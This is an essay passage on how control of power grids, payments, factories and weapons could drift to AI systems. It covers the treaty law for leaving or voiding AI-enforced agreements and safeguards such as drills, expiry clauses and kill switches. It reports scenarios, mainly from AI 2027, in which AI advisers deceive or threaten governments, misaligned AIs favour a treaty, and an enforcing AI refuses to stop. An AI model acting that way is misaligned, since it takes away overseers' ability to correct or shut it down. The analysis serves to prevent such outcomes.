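Estimates of network autonomy across whole companies vary a lot. In a TM Forum survey, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above on the group's scale. A study by the consultancy Accenture put 79% of telecoms companies at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. TM Forum has found its rating method too subjective and is revising it.

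China Mobile shows how a company might come to depend on automation. TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center* explains that the company aimed to eliminate as much manual work as possible in running and maintaining its network. The company reports needing over 30% fewer people for back-office operations and maintenance, and repairing faults about 30% faster. Customers benefit from the faster repairs, but the staff figure isn't enough to tell whether the remaining engineers could run the network by hand, because nobody has reported how many engineers that would take.

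The benefits of machine control can be greatest in an emergency, when people would find it hardest to refuse them. During a winter storm in January 2026 that cut power to more than a million American customers, T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep phones connected. But the research firm TeckNexus found that none of the 50 operators it tracks had removed human reviewers from unusual cases.

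### Payments, trading and personal agents

For years, banks have let software make small decisions on its own. A fraud-detection model can decline a card payment in a fraction of a second, and a person usually gets involved only if the customer complains.

Trading programs also act unless somebody stops them, and stopping them can take too long. In August 2012 faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Automatic safeguards can act faster. When American share prices collapsed on 6 May 2010, an exchange's safeguard paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Cancelling orders protects the market from a faulty program, but human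 traders could not replace the programs at today's speed and volume.

AI agents have only recently begun to spend their users' money. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, asked users to confirm before it placed an order. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that most people would at first refuse to let agents buy things unsupervised, and that automatic approval of small purchases would become normal as people came to trust the agents. In Anthropic's market experiment, agents made small purchases without approval from the start. Delegated spending gives agents economic power when it extends to a company's payments to suppliers or a ministry's budget.

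### Factories and weapons

A few factories already run for long periods without workers present. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build other robots since 2001, sometimes leaving them unattended for weeks. People still design the robots, supply the parts and repair the machines, so the factory is far from being able to reproduce itself.

Militaries automate both individual weapons and command systems. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles have had automatic modes for decades, because a sailor could not aim fast enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes newer command software, built by defence contractors, that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. An American programme called Joint All-Domain Command and Control aims to connect sensors and commanders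 across all the armed forces and use AI to sort the incoming information. One of its five priorities is to include the communications used to command nuclear weapons.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a commander with six minutes to respond would have to rely on an AI's summary of what was happening to make that decision.

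### Who owns the machines

The owner of a power station can sell it, replace its software or give the profits away, and a court can enforce those rights against whoever operates it. AI systems generally cannot own property because the law does not treat them as persons. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. British companies must have at least one human director, and Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human.

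Under these rules, AI could still direct a company in practice, because human directors could approve whatever it recommended and still satisfy the law. Wyoming went further in 2021 with a law that let certain companies choose to be managed by software, provided that the software could be changed. An AI system with the password to a cryptocurrency account could also spend the money without legally owning it.

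A special economic zone could loosen these limits by giving an area its own business rules. In the zones of *AI 2027*, early investors become trillionaires, so people still own much of the wealth. Taking back a zone's privileges can be expensive. Honduras let private zones write many of their own regulations, then in 2022 repealed the law that created them. The company behind one zone, Próspera, responded by claiming almost $11 billion under a trade treaty.

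International bodies could change legal control even more, because a treaty can allow them to own property and protect it from national courts. The United Nations already has both rights. Suppose North and South gave their power stations to a joint authority whose charter told its human board to follow the dispatcher's decisions. The governments would only need to agree on the charter, without recognising AI as a person. The AI would own nothing, but neither parliament could order the authority to use a different program, and a court in either country might have to dismiss a case against the authority.

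### A million robots a month

Machines could also gain control by building new infrastructure instead of taking over what exists. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine this happening in special economic zones in 2028. The AI system Agent-5 directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, telling them how to build each factory. Some factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most make equipment for more factories. By the end of the year, the factories produce a million robots a month.

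The human economy doubles about every twenty years. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the robot economy could double in about a year by itself, and faster at first because it could buy what it needed from people. They base this partly on Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which can make 750,000 cars a year, or 1.5 million tonnes at about two tonnes each. Judging from the weight of the Empire State Building, they think the factory weighs well under a million tonnes, so it produces more than its own weight every year.

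They also point to the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make aircraft and tanks. In their story, superintelligent planners do something similar about five times as fast. They think much faster growth is possible in the longer run, since some plants and insects can reproduce within weeks. They accept that all of this is very hard to predict.

Wartime production supports part of the argument. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so annual production doubled four times in four years. But the economy as a whole never grew by more than about 19% in a year. Aircraft production could grow so fast because it took metal, workers and factory space from other industries. A robot economy could do the same while it was small, but would eventually have to expand its own supplies.

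### Energy, materials, permits and parts

Current robot production is far below the level in the story. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, or about 45,000 a month. A million a month would be 22 times that rate, and five months' output would exceed the roughly 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the time. Most of the robots in use were arms fixed in place, while the robots in the story would also have to build factories.

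The precision gears, motors and magnets for a million robots would be harder to obtain than the metal. If each robot weighed 100 kilograms, the million would weigh 100,000 tonnes, less than the cars the Shanghai factory makes each month. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that China's new controls on exports of rare-earth magnets had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. A treaty between the United States and China could remove those controls.

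The comparison with a car factory also leaves out the factory's suppliers. Cars contain steel, glass and chips from other plants, which depend on mines and power stations. To double in a year, the robot economy would have to double this whole supply chain. New mines often take more than fifteen years from discovery to production. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that millions of superintelligences would find new deposits and invent new ways to extract metals, perhaps with robots on the seabed. That might shorten the search, but building and testing the equipment would still take time.

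Data centres show how such limits combine. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* that worries about supply chains are growing and that more than half of operators have difficulty finding qualified staff. A shortage in one area can delay work in others, and Donnellan and colleagues say these limits can slow data centre construction. Most of the operators have enough power for their near-term plans, however, so the survey is evidence that shortages can slow construction, but not that they set a fixed limit on it.

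Permits would be the easiest limit to remove, because a government can waive them. AI may also help with related delays, and the Genesis Mission funds tools to speed up the studies engineers do before connecting a new plant to the grid. But waivers and faster studies don't supply the transformers. These obstacles make a one-year doubling doubtful in 2028, but they don't rule out fast growth later, once machines have built more of their own suppliers.

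### From 1% to half of all output

The effect of the growth rate is easiest to see with a simple illustration. Suppose machines run a sector that produces 1% of the world's output, and the other 99% doubles every twenty years. If the machine sector doubles every year, after *t* years the two parts will have grown to

machine sector: 2^*t*

everything else: 99 × 2^(*t*/20).

Machine and human output are equal when 2^(0.95*t*) = 99, which gives *t* ≈ 7 years. After five years, machines would produce about 21% of output, and after ten, about 88%. If a treaty were reviewed every five years, most of the change would happen before the second review.

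If the machine sector instead grew by 20% a year, slightly faster than the American economy at its wartime peak, the two parts would be equal after about 31 years, when 1.2^*t* = 99 × 2^(*t*/20). Machines would produce 4% of output after ten years and 16% after twenty, which would leave several more reviews in which to change course.

The starting share matters much less than the growth rate. A machine sector that began at 0.1% would reach half in about ten and a half years if it doubled every year, and in about 47 years if it grew 20% a year.

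The illustration assumes that nothing runs short and that the rest of the economy neither gains nor loses from the machines. In the faster case, if the machine sector began with 1% of the world's electricity and its use rose in step with its output, by the seventh year it would need 28% more electricity than the whole world generates today. Half of the sector's electricity supply would have to come online in the final year, whereas world generation grew by about 4% in 2024.

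### Why a share of output is not control

A sector that produced 60% of output could still be under human control. Its owners could change its goals, a government could tax it, and engineers could shut down a factory that did not follow instructions. People would have far more wealth than today and could decide how to use it. The drift view concerns whether they would keep the power to decide as their labour became less valuable.

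A small sector can also matter far more than its share of the economy suggests. Farming produces about 1% of American output, but the country could not go without food for a month. Machines that controlled electricity, chips and payments could disrupt almost everything else while accounting for a small part of the economy. A treaty could put those systems under machine control long before any robot boom.

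A sector's share of output can fall even as people depend on it more. If machines cut the price of electricity by 90% and people used three times as much, spending on it would fall by 70%. The sector would shrink in economic statistics while homes and factories came to rely on it more. A government that watched only output could therefore miss the systems that gave machines the most control.

### Signs that people could no longer take over

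The most direct test of the fourth level compares how long people would need to restore an adequate service without the AI with how long the public could manage in the meantime. A country could still stop relying on the AI if engineers could restart a grid by hand in six hours and hospitals had fuel for four days, but not if retraining staff took nine months. Repeating the test before each renewal of a treaty would show the trend while there was still time to hire people.

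Inspectors would need to run drills to measure the first figure, since managers might overestimate what their staff could do. In a drill, inspectors could cut off the AI without warning, count how many functions moved safely to ordinary automation, and record how many qualified people each shift needed and how many it had. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that workers keep up their manual skills by practising with other sources of information, including separate temperature and vibration sensors and their own senses.

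A drill should also test whether another company's AI could take over. If it could do so within a day, the country would still depend on AI but could replace a system it no longer trusted. The drill could also check whether the new system could read the old one's records. Auditors could then pick 100 past decisions at random and try to explain them from the logs. If they could explain 95 one year but only 40 a few years later, people would be losing the knowledge they needed to take over from the AI, even if the service had never failed.

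The most useful figure for a robot economy would be the share of its parts, energy and repairs that still came from businesses people could run themselves. As long as that share stayed large, people could slow the machines by withholding supplies. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, only a few niche industries still trade with the robots by late 2029, for example by collecting old equipment and selling it to them as scrap.

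## Could the transfer be undone?

A government can take its power grid back from the machines only if it is legally free to leave the treaty, able to supply electricity without them, and strong enough to switch them off if they resist. In the invented electricity agreement, South could lawfully leave with a year's notice but would then face several winters of blackouts. The Chinese leaders in *AI 2027*'s decoy treaty would have a strong legal case against the United States, but by the time they discovered the deal, their own infrastructure would be enforcing it.

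### Leaving lawfully

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows the parties to end a treaty at any time if they all agree (Article 54), so North and South could scrap their agreement whenever they both wanted to. A state acting alone has to use the treaty's own exit clause. Without one, it usually has no right to leave, and where an exception applies it must give at least twelve months' notice (Article 56). A government elected on a promise to change the terms would still be bound by them, because a state can't use its own laws to justify failing to perform a treaty (Article 27).

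A state can also end a two-party treaty if the other side seriously breaches it (Article 60). If a machine enforced the terms perfectly, neither side could breach them, so neither could end the treaty this way.

That leaves the argument that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. After the fall of communism, Hungary used this argument to try to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube. Czechoslovakia diverted much of the river into a canal on its own territory in 1992. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument and held that the treaty was still in force. A state that signed an AI treaty would have similar trouble, because it could hardly claim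 that nobody foresaw rapid progress in AI.

### Deceived by its own adviser

A state can void its consent if it signed because of "the fraudulent conduct of another negotiating State" (Article 49), or because another negotiating state corrupted its representative, directly or indirectly (Article 50). Suppose South's own AI adviser lied about an annex and North didn't know. As these articles are worded, South has no claim, because no other state deceived it or corrupted its representative.

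South's position would be much better if North's government had known about the deception. In the decoy treaty, the White House learns of the secret bargain from its own AI and goes ahead anyway. China could call that fraud by the United States, even though most of the false statements came from China's own AI. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs deceive both governments, so neither could accuse the other of fraud.

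A state deceived only by its own adviser would have to rely on error (Article 48). Its belief that the enforcing AI had no goals except the treaty could count as an essential assumption under the article. But a state that had reason to suspect an error cannot use the article, and North would point out that researchers had warned about deceptive AI for years.

In 1962, the International Court of Justice ruled in a case that involved a similar reliance on outside experts. A 1904 treaty set part of the border between Siam (now Thailand) and French-ruled Cambodia along a watershed. Siam lacked the technical means to survey it and asked French officers to draw the maps. Their map put the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, and Siam accepted the map and asked for more copies. Half a century later, Thailand argued that the map was wrong. The court awarded the temple to Cambodia, partly because Siamese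 officials had seen the map and raised no objection. A government that accepted an AI-written annex without having its own experts check it could lose a later challenge to the annex for the same reason.

A state loses even a good claim of error, fraud or corruption if, after learning the facts, it agrees that the treaty remains in force or carries on as if it did (Article 45). South's minister understood the problem at the fifth renewal and signed, which would probably have ended any claim about the earlier texts.

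A state would have a stronger case if its AI had threatened the negotiator instead of lying. Consent obtained by threatening a state's representative has no legal effect (Article 51), and the article does not require the threats to come from another state. A treaty is also void if it was procured by a threat of force that violates the principles of the United Nations Charter (Article 52). Those principles were written for states, so it is unclear whether they would cover the threats that two AIs make in Steven Veld's story for the AI Futures Project.

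A state that wants to void a treaty must also notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects and they find no solution within a year, either side can ask for conciliation, but the conciliators' report is not binding. Establishing that the treaty is void would still be worthwhile, because a party can then require the others to restore the earlier position as far as possible (Article 69). Ordinary withdrawal only ends future obligations and leaves existing arrangements as they are (Article 70). South could therefore ask North to help replace its closed power stations if South proved fraud, but not if it simply withdrew.

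### Living without the machines

When a government switches off a system that runs electricity, food deliveries or payments, the harm begins at once, but the benefits of regaining control may take years. Without electricity, water pumps and card terminals soon stop, and food spoils in warehouses. A government that left a treaty on principle could therefore lose office before it opened its first new power station.

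Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have shown that countries can leave a shared power grid safely if they prepare. For three decades after they regained independence from the Soviet Union in the early 1990s, their grids still ran at a frequency controlled from Moscow. In 2018 they agreed on a plan to leave. They built new lines and equipment, and disconnected in February 2025. After running on their own for about a day, they joined the continental European grid, and almost nobody lost power. The project cost about €1.6 billion, most of it paid by the European Union.

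An emergency can shorten the process. Ukraine had spent several years preparing to leave the same Russian-controlled system and planned to join the European grid in 2023. It disconnected for a short test on 24 February 2022, hours before Russia invaded, and never reconnected. Three weeks later it joined the European grid. Ukraine could move that fast because its engineers had already done most of the work and the operators of a much larger grid were willing to help. A country leaving an agreement that covered every neighbour's grid would have nowhere else to connect.

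Greece was much less able to manage alone when it considered leaving the euro. In the summer of 2015 its banks closed for three weeks, and people could withdraw only €60 a day from cash machines. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected its creditors' terms in a free referendum. The government had no way to carry out that decision, because the alternative to a deal was to leave the euro with no working currency to replace it. About a week later it accepted terms that were in some ways harsher.

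People can also overestimate how much they depend on a system. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, its former operators expected traffic to collapse without their foreign pilots. Most of those pilots left in September, but the Egyptians and their new recruits kept the ships moving. A few trained people were enough at first, and Egypt could hire more pilots from other countries. An AI that warned officials they could not manage without it might also be mistaken or lying, and only a trial run without it would show whether the warning was true.

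Lost skills are harder to replace when nobody else has them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* says that an institution could in theory rebuild lost expertise, but only with steady funding, which would have to compete with urgent crises. If South announced that it would leave in eight years and began building plants and training operators, it might avoid blackouts, but two or three governments would have to pay for the exit and leave most of the benefit to their successors. Chin and colleagues also count giving up after one failed attempt as a way of losing the ability to set goals. If South's first attempt caused a week of blackouts, later governments might never try again.

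### Switching off a machine that resists

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines three extreme measures the United States could take at short notice against a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. They are damaging electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the dangerous one. None looks reliable. The pulses might do more harm to the power lines people need than to computers in shielded buildings, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services and probably leave parts of it working. A hunting AI might get out of control.

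Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before such a crisis and, above all, prevent it. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. These would be much more useful against an AI that enforces a treaty, because the treaty would probably list where the AI's chips are. But if the same AI also ran the power grid, engineers would first need a way to cut power to the data centre without blacking out the nearest city.

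They would also need to know what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in deciding how to respond was working out who was responsible. If South lost power the day after it gave notice, the cause might be the enforcing AI, sabotage by North, or a mistake by South's inexperienced operators. South could wrongly blame North for its own operators' mistake and start a conflict.

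### How treaty chips close the exit

An appendix to *AI 2027* shows how a treaty could make leaving dangerous even if the AI enforcing it never deceived anyone. Two rival countries replace their AI systems with a treaty-bound AI in stages, each watching the other do the same. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if one country changes its mind when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's. They give figures only for this case, but a simple illustration shows what happens at other stages.

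Suppose each country has one unit of compute, and a share *f* of each unit already runs the treaty-bound AI. A country that leaves alone keeps 1 − *f* units and faces *f* units at home plus one unit abroad, so its strength relative to its opponents is

(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 + *f*).

If both countries leave together, they keep 2(1 − *f*) units between them and face 2*f*, which gives

(1 − *f*) ÷ *f*.

| Share replaced (*f*) | One country leaves alone | Both leave together |
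|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 9.00 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A country that leaves the treaty alone is at a disadvantage as soon as the first chip is replaced, while two countries that leave together have the advantage until half the chips are replaced. If neither government would risk a fight with less than half its opponents' strength, leaving alone becomes too dangerous once a third of the chips have been replaced. If the countries replaced all their chips at a steady pace over a year, they would reach that point after four months and lose their joint advantage after six. During the two months in between, neither could safely leave alone, but they could still leave together with an advantage.

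The governments would have to trust each other to use that opportunity. If one switched sides and the other hesitated, the first would face its rival's whole arsenal. They might also get the same bad advice. In Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, every country's AI recommends staying in the treaty during the months when people could still leave.

The stronger country would remain able to withdraw from the treaty on its own for longer. If A has one unit of compute and B has half a unit, A would be at least as strong as its opponents until a quarter of the chips in both countries had been replaced. At 30%, A would have 0.88 times as much compute as its opponents, and B would have only 0.30 times as much as its own. B would therefore give up more of its freedom by signing, even though both countries replaced the same share of their chips.

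Hidden chips would not help much. If a country secretly kept an extra 5% of a unit until the replacement was 80% complete and then withdrew alone, its ratio would be 0.14 instead of 0.11. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the treaty-bound systems to search for hidden data centres once they run most of the infrastructure, so even this reserve might not last.

This arithmetic assumes that compute equals power, but soldiers, nuclear weapons and control of electricity would also affect the result. If people could cut off electricity to the new chips, they might be able to leave the treaty safely even after 80% of the compute had been transferred. If the treaty-bound AI controlled the electricity, it might win with only 20% by cutting off the old chips. The arithmetic also assumes that people control the old chips. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, those chips run misaligned AIs that want the treaty,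 so people could not count on any of the compute even at the beginning.

The parties to a treaty have a legal right to end it together, so a properly designed AI enforcer should not resist if they do. They would need their combined advantage over the AI only if it refused to recognise their decision, either because it had other goals or because its instructions didn't cover termination.

### Goals that outlast their authors

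In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. They claim that such lock-in would be technically feasible, not that it will happen.

Human institutions change partly because their founders die and successors see things differently. Software doesn't have to age, and an institution could store exact copies of its goals in many places. If a dispute arose about what the founders meant, it could restart an old copy of the AI that had understood them and ask. It could also compare newer systems with the original and replace any that had drifted. Finnveden and colleagues think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such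 an institution, and gave it the means to defend itself, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate opposition from other capable agents would be likely to stop it. A treaty enforced by AI is an obvious form for that agreement to take.

Storing several copies of the institution's goals protects them against accidental damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and every year the institution repairs the bad copies to match the majority. With five copies, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is about one in 100,000. With fifteen, the chance that eight or more fail is about one in 1.7 trillion. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A software fault in every copy, or an attack on all of them at once, could still change the goals within hours.

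*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds reasons why opposition might fade. New inventions have often disrupted existing powers, but this would stop if civilisation reached "technological maturity", the hypothetical point at which all major technologies exist. Better prediction would make rulers less likely to lose power by mistake. If people settled other star systems and found them much easier to defend than to attack, whoever held them might keep them indefinitely.

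These conditions are very different from those of an electricity treaty in the 2030s, when new inventions would still be appearing, rivals would be close by, and predictions could be wrong. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very long-term future, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* later made the case in much more detail, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

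Preserving goals exactly may also be easier than applying them to a changed world. Suppose the rationing formula ranks hospitals above data centres, and in 2090 most medical care comes from software in data centres. An unchanged AI from the 2030s might not understand whether those data centres should count as hospitals, while an AI that had learned enough to decide might no longer interpret the goals as its founders did. This problem would be smaller if engineers could store an AI's goals in a separate file and protect it while the rest of the system learned. Present models do not store goals and knowledge separately, so an institution would have to check the behaviour of each updated system. Like any treaty-bound AI, the scheme also depends on somebody solving the alignment problem first.

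A lock-in can do plenty of harm within decades. *Policy myopia* warns that values written in 2026 into AI systems that govern could no longer match what people believe by 2050. In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had electricity. A formula for rationing electricity written then could reasonably have ignored farms, but the same formula would have been absurd twenty-five years later.

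### When a loss is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Long dependence on a machine, or failure to recover control by a particular date, is not enough to meet this test.

The analysis uses *H* for how much effective influence people have now, from 0 to 1, and *Q* for the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. *H* can be low while *Q* is high. South, for example, has little say over how its electricity is shared, but it has money, universities and a legal right to leave, so it could probably recover within a decade. Conversely, a country partway through replacing its chips might still make most of its own decisions while its chance of keeping that ability fell every week.

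Neither quantity has an agreed scale, but a simple calculation shows why the prospects of recovery matter more than the length of the loss. Suppose people who have lost control have a 5% chance of regaining it each year. If that chance stays constant, they have a 99.4% chance of recovering within a century. Now suppose the chance is also 5% in the first year, so the two situations look identical at first, but it then shrinks by a tenth each year as engineers retire and old equipment disappears. Their chance of ever recovering is then only about 40%.

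Anyone who calls a transfer permanent would have to explain why nobody could ever reverse it. The lack of an exit clause would not be enough, since both parties could still agree to leave. Nor would lost skills, if people could train again, although a few decades of poverty in the meantime would be terrible. The strongest case would be an enforcing AI that controlled nearly all the compute and weapons, refused a joint order to stop, and could maintain its goals and equipment without human help. Even that case would fail if somebody later found a flaw in it.

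### Keeping a way back

Some safeguards would be easy to add if negotiators included them from the start. The simplest is an expiry date, but South's agreement expired every five years and South still lost control. By its final version, the agreement renewed itself unless both parliaments objected. A better clause would end the agreement unless both parliaments voted to keep it. The parties would also have to settle what happened on expiry. If expiry would cut off the electricity, parliament would accept almost any new text, so the agreement should fall back to an arrangement that people could run.

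The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002 after fifty years, with little disruption, because the members had arranged for another European body to take over the Community's work. The Community's powers did not return to national governments. An expiry date gives people an occasion to take back control, but they still have to choose to do so and prepare for it.

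A staged handover gives the parties time to find problems. When the United States agreed in 1977 to give Panama the canal, the two countries allowed more than twenty years for the transfer and trained Panamanians to run the canal. By the end of 1999, Panamanians made up more than nine-tenths of the workforce. A transfer to machines could also proceed in steps. Before each new step, people would have to take back what they handed over in the previous one, as a drill, and then hand it over again. In the chip illustration, the parties could stop after replacing a third of the chips. A country leaving alone would then have half its opponents' strength, while both leaving together would have twice the enforcer's. However, the remaining two-thirds of the chips could still run forbidden AI, so human inspectors would have more to check.

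Manual fallback needs equipment as well as trained people. South would be 1.5 gigawatts short of reserves if it left. If keeping an idle gigawatt ready costs €50 million a year, covering the shortage would cost €75 million a year. If South uses half of the two countries' 400 terawatt-hours, that comes to about €1.50 a year for a household using 4,000 kilowatt-hours. This is fifteen times the cost of keeping the operators, but it is still cheap insurance. The treaty should require both countries to pay for it, because otherwise each would be tempted to save the money and rely on the other.

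People also need to be able to change the terms without the machine's permission. *Governance by Design* (2026), which proposes institutions for large societies of AI agents, expects those institutions to resist being dismantled once established. It therefore proposes building in two functions from the start, one to stop the agents' values from drifting and another to let people revise those values through a deliberate process. The second would be harder to add later, because the first would already be working to prevent change.

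A treaty could require the enforcing AI to accept any amendment or termination that both countries approved. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, but the AI would need a way to recognise their decision. Each parliament could hold a cryptographic key, and human witnesses could confirm the vote. Engineers would have to test the procedure regularly by changing a minor term and checking that the AI complied. They would also need a separate, physical way to cut its power, in case it accepted small changes but refused a large one.

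Negotiators may resist these safeguards because a promise that is easy to withdraw offers a rival little reassurance. A country that could leave overnight might be secretly preparing to race ahead. Requiring both countries' consent for major changes would ease much of this worry, since neither could free itself at the other's expense. But it would not help citizens who wanted to end the arrangement if both governments wanted to keep it. The treaty could let either parliament, or a referendum in either country, force a return to human operation after a few years' notice. This would slightly weaken each country's promise, but the other would have those years to prepare.
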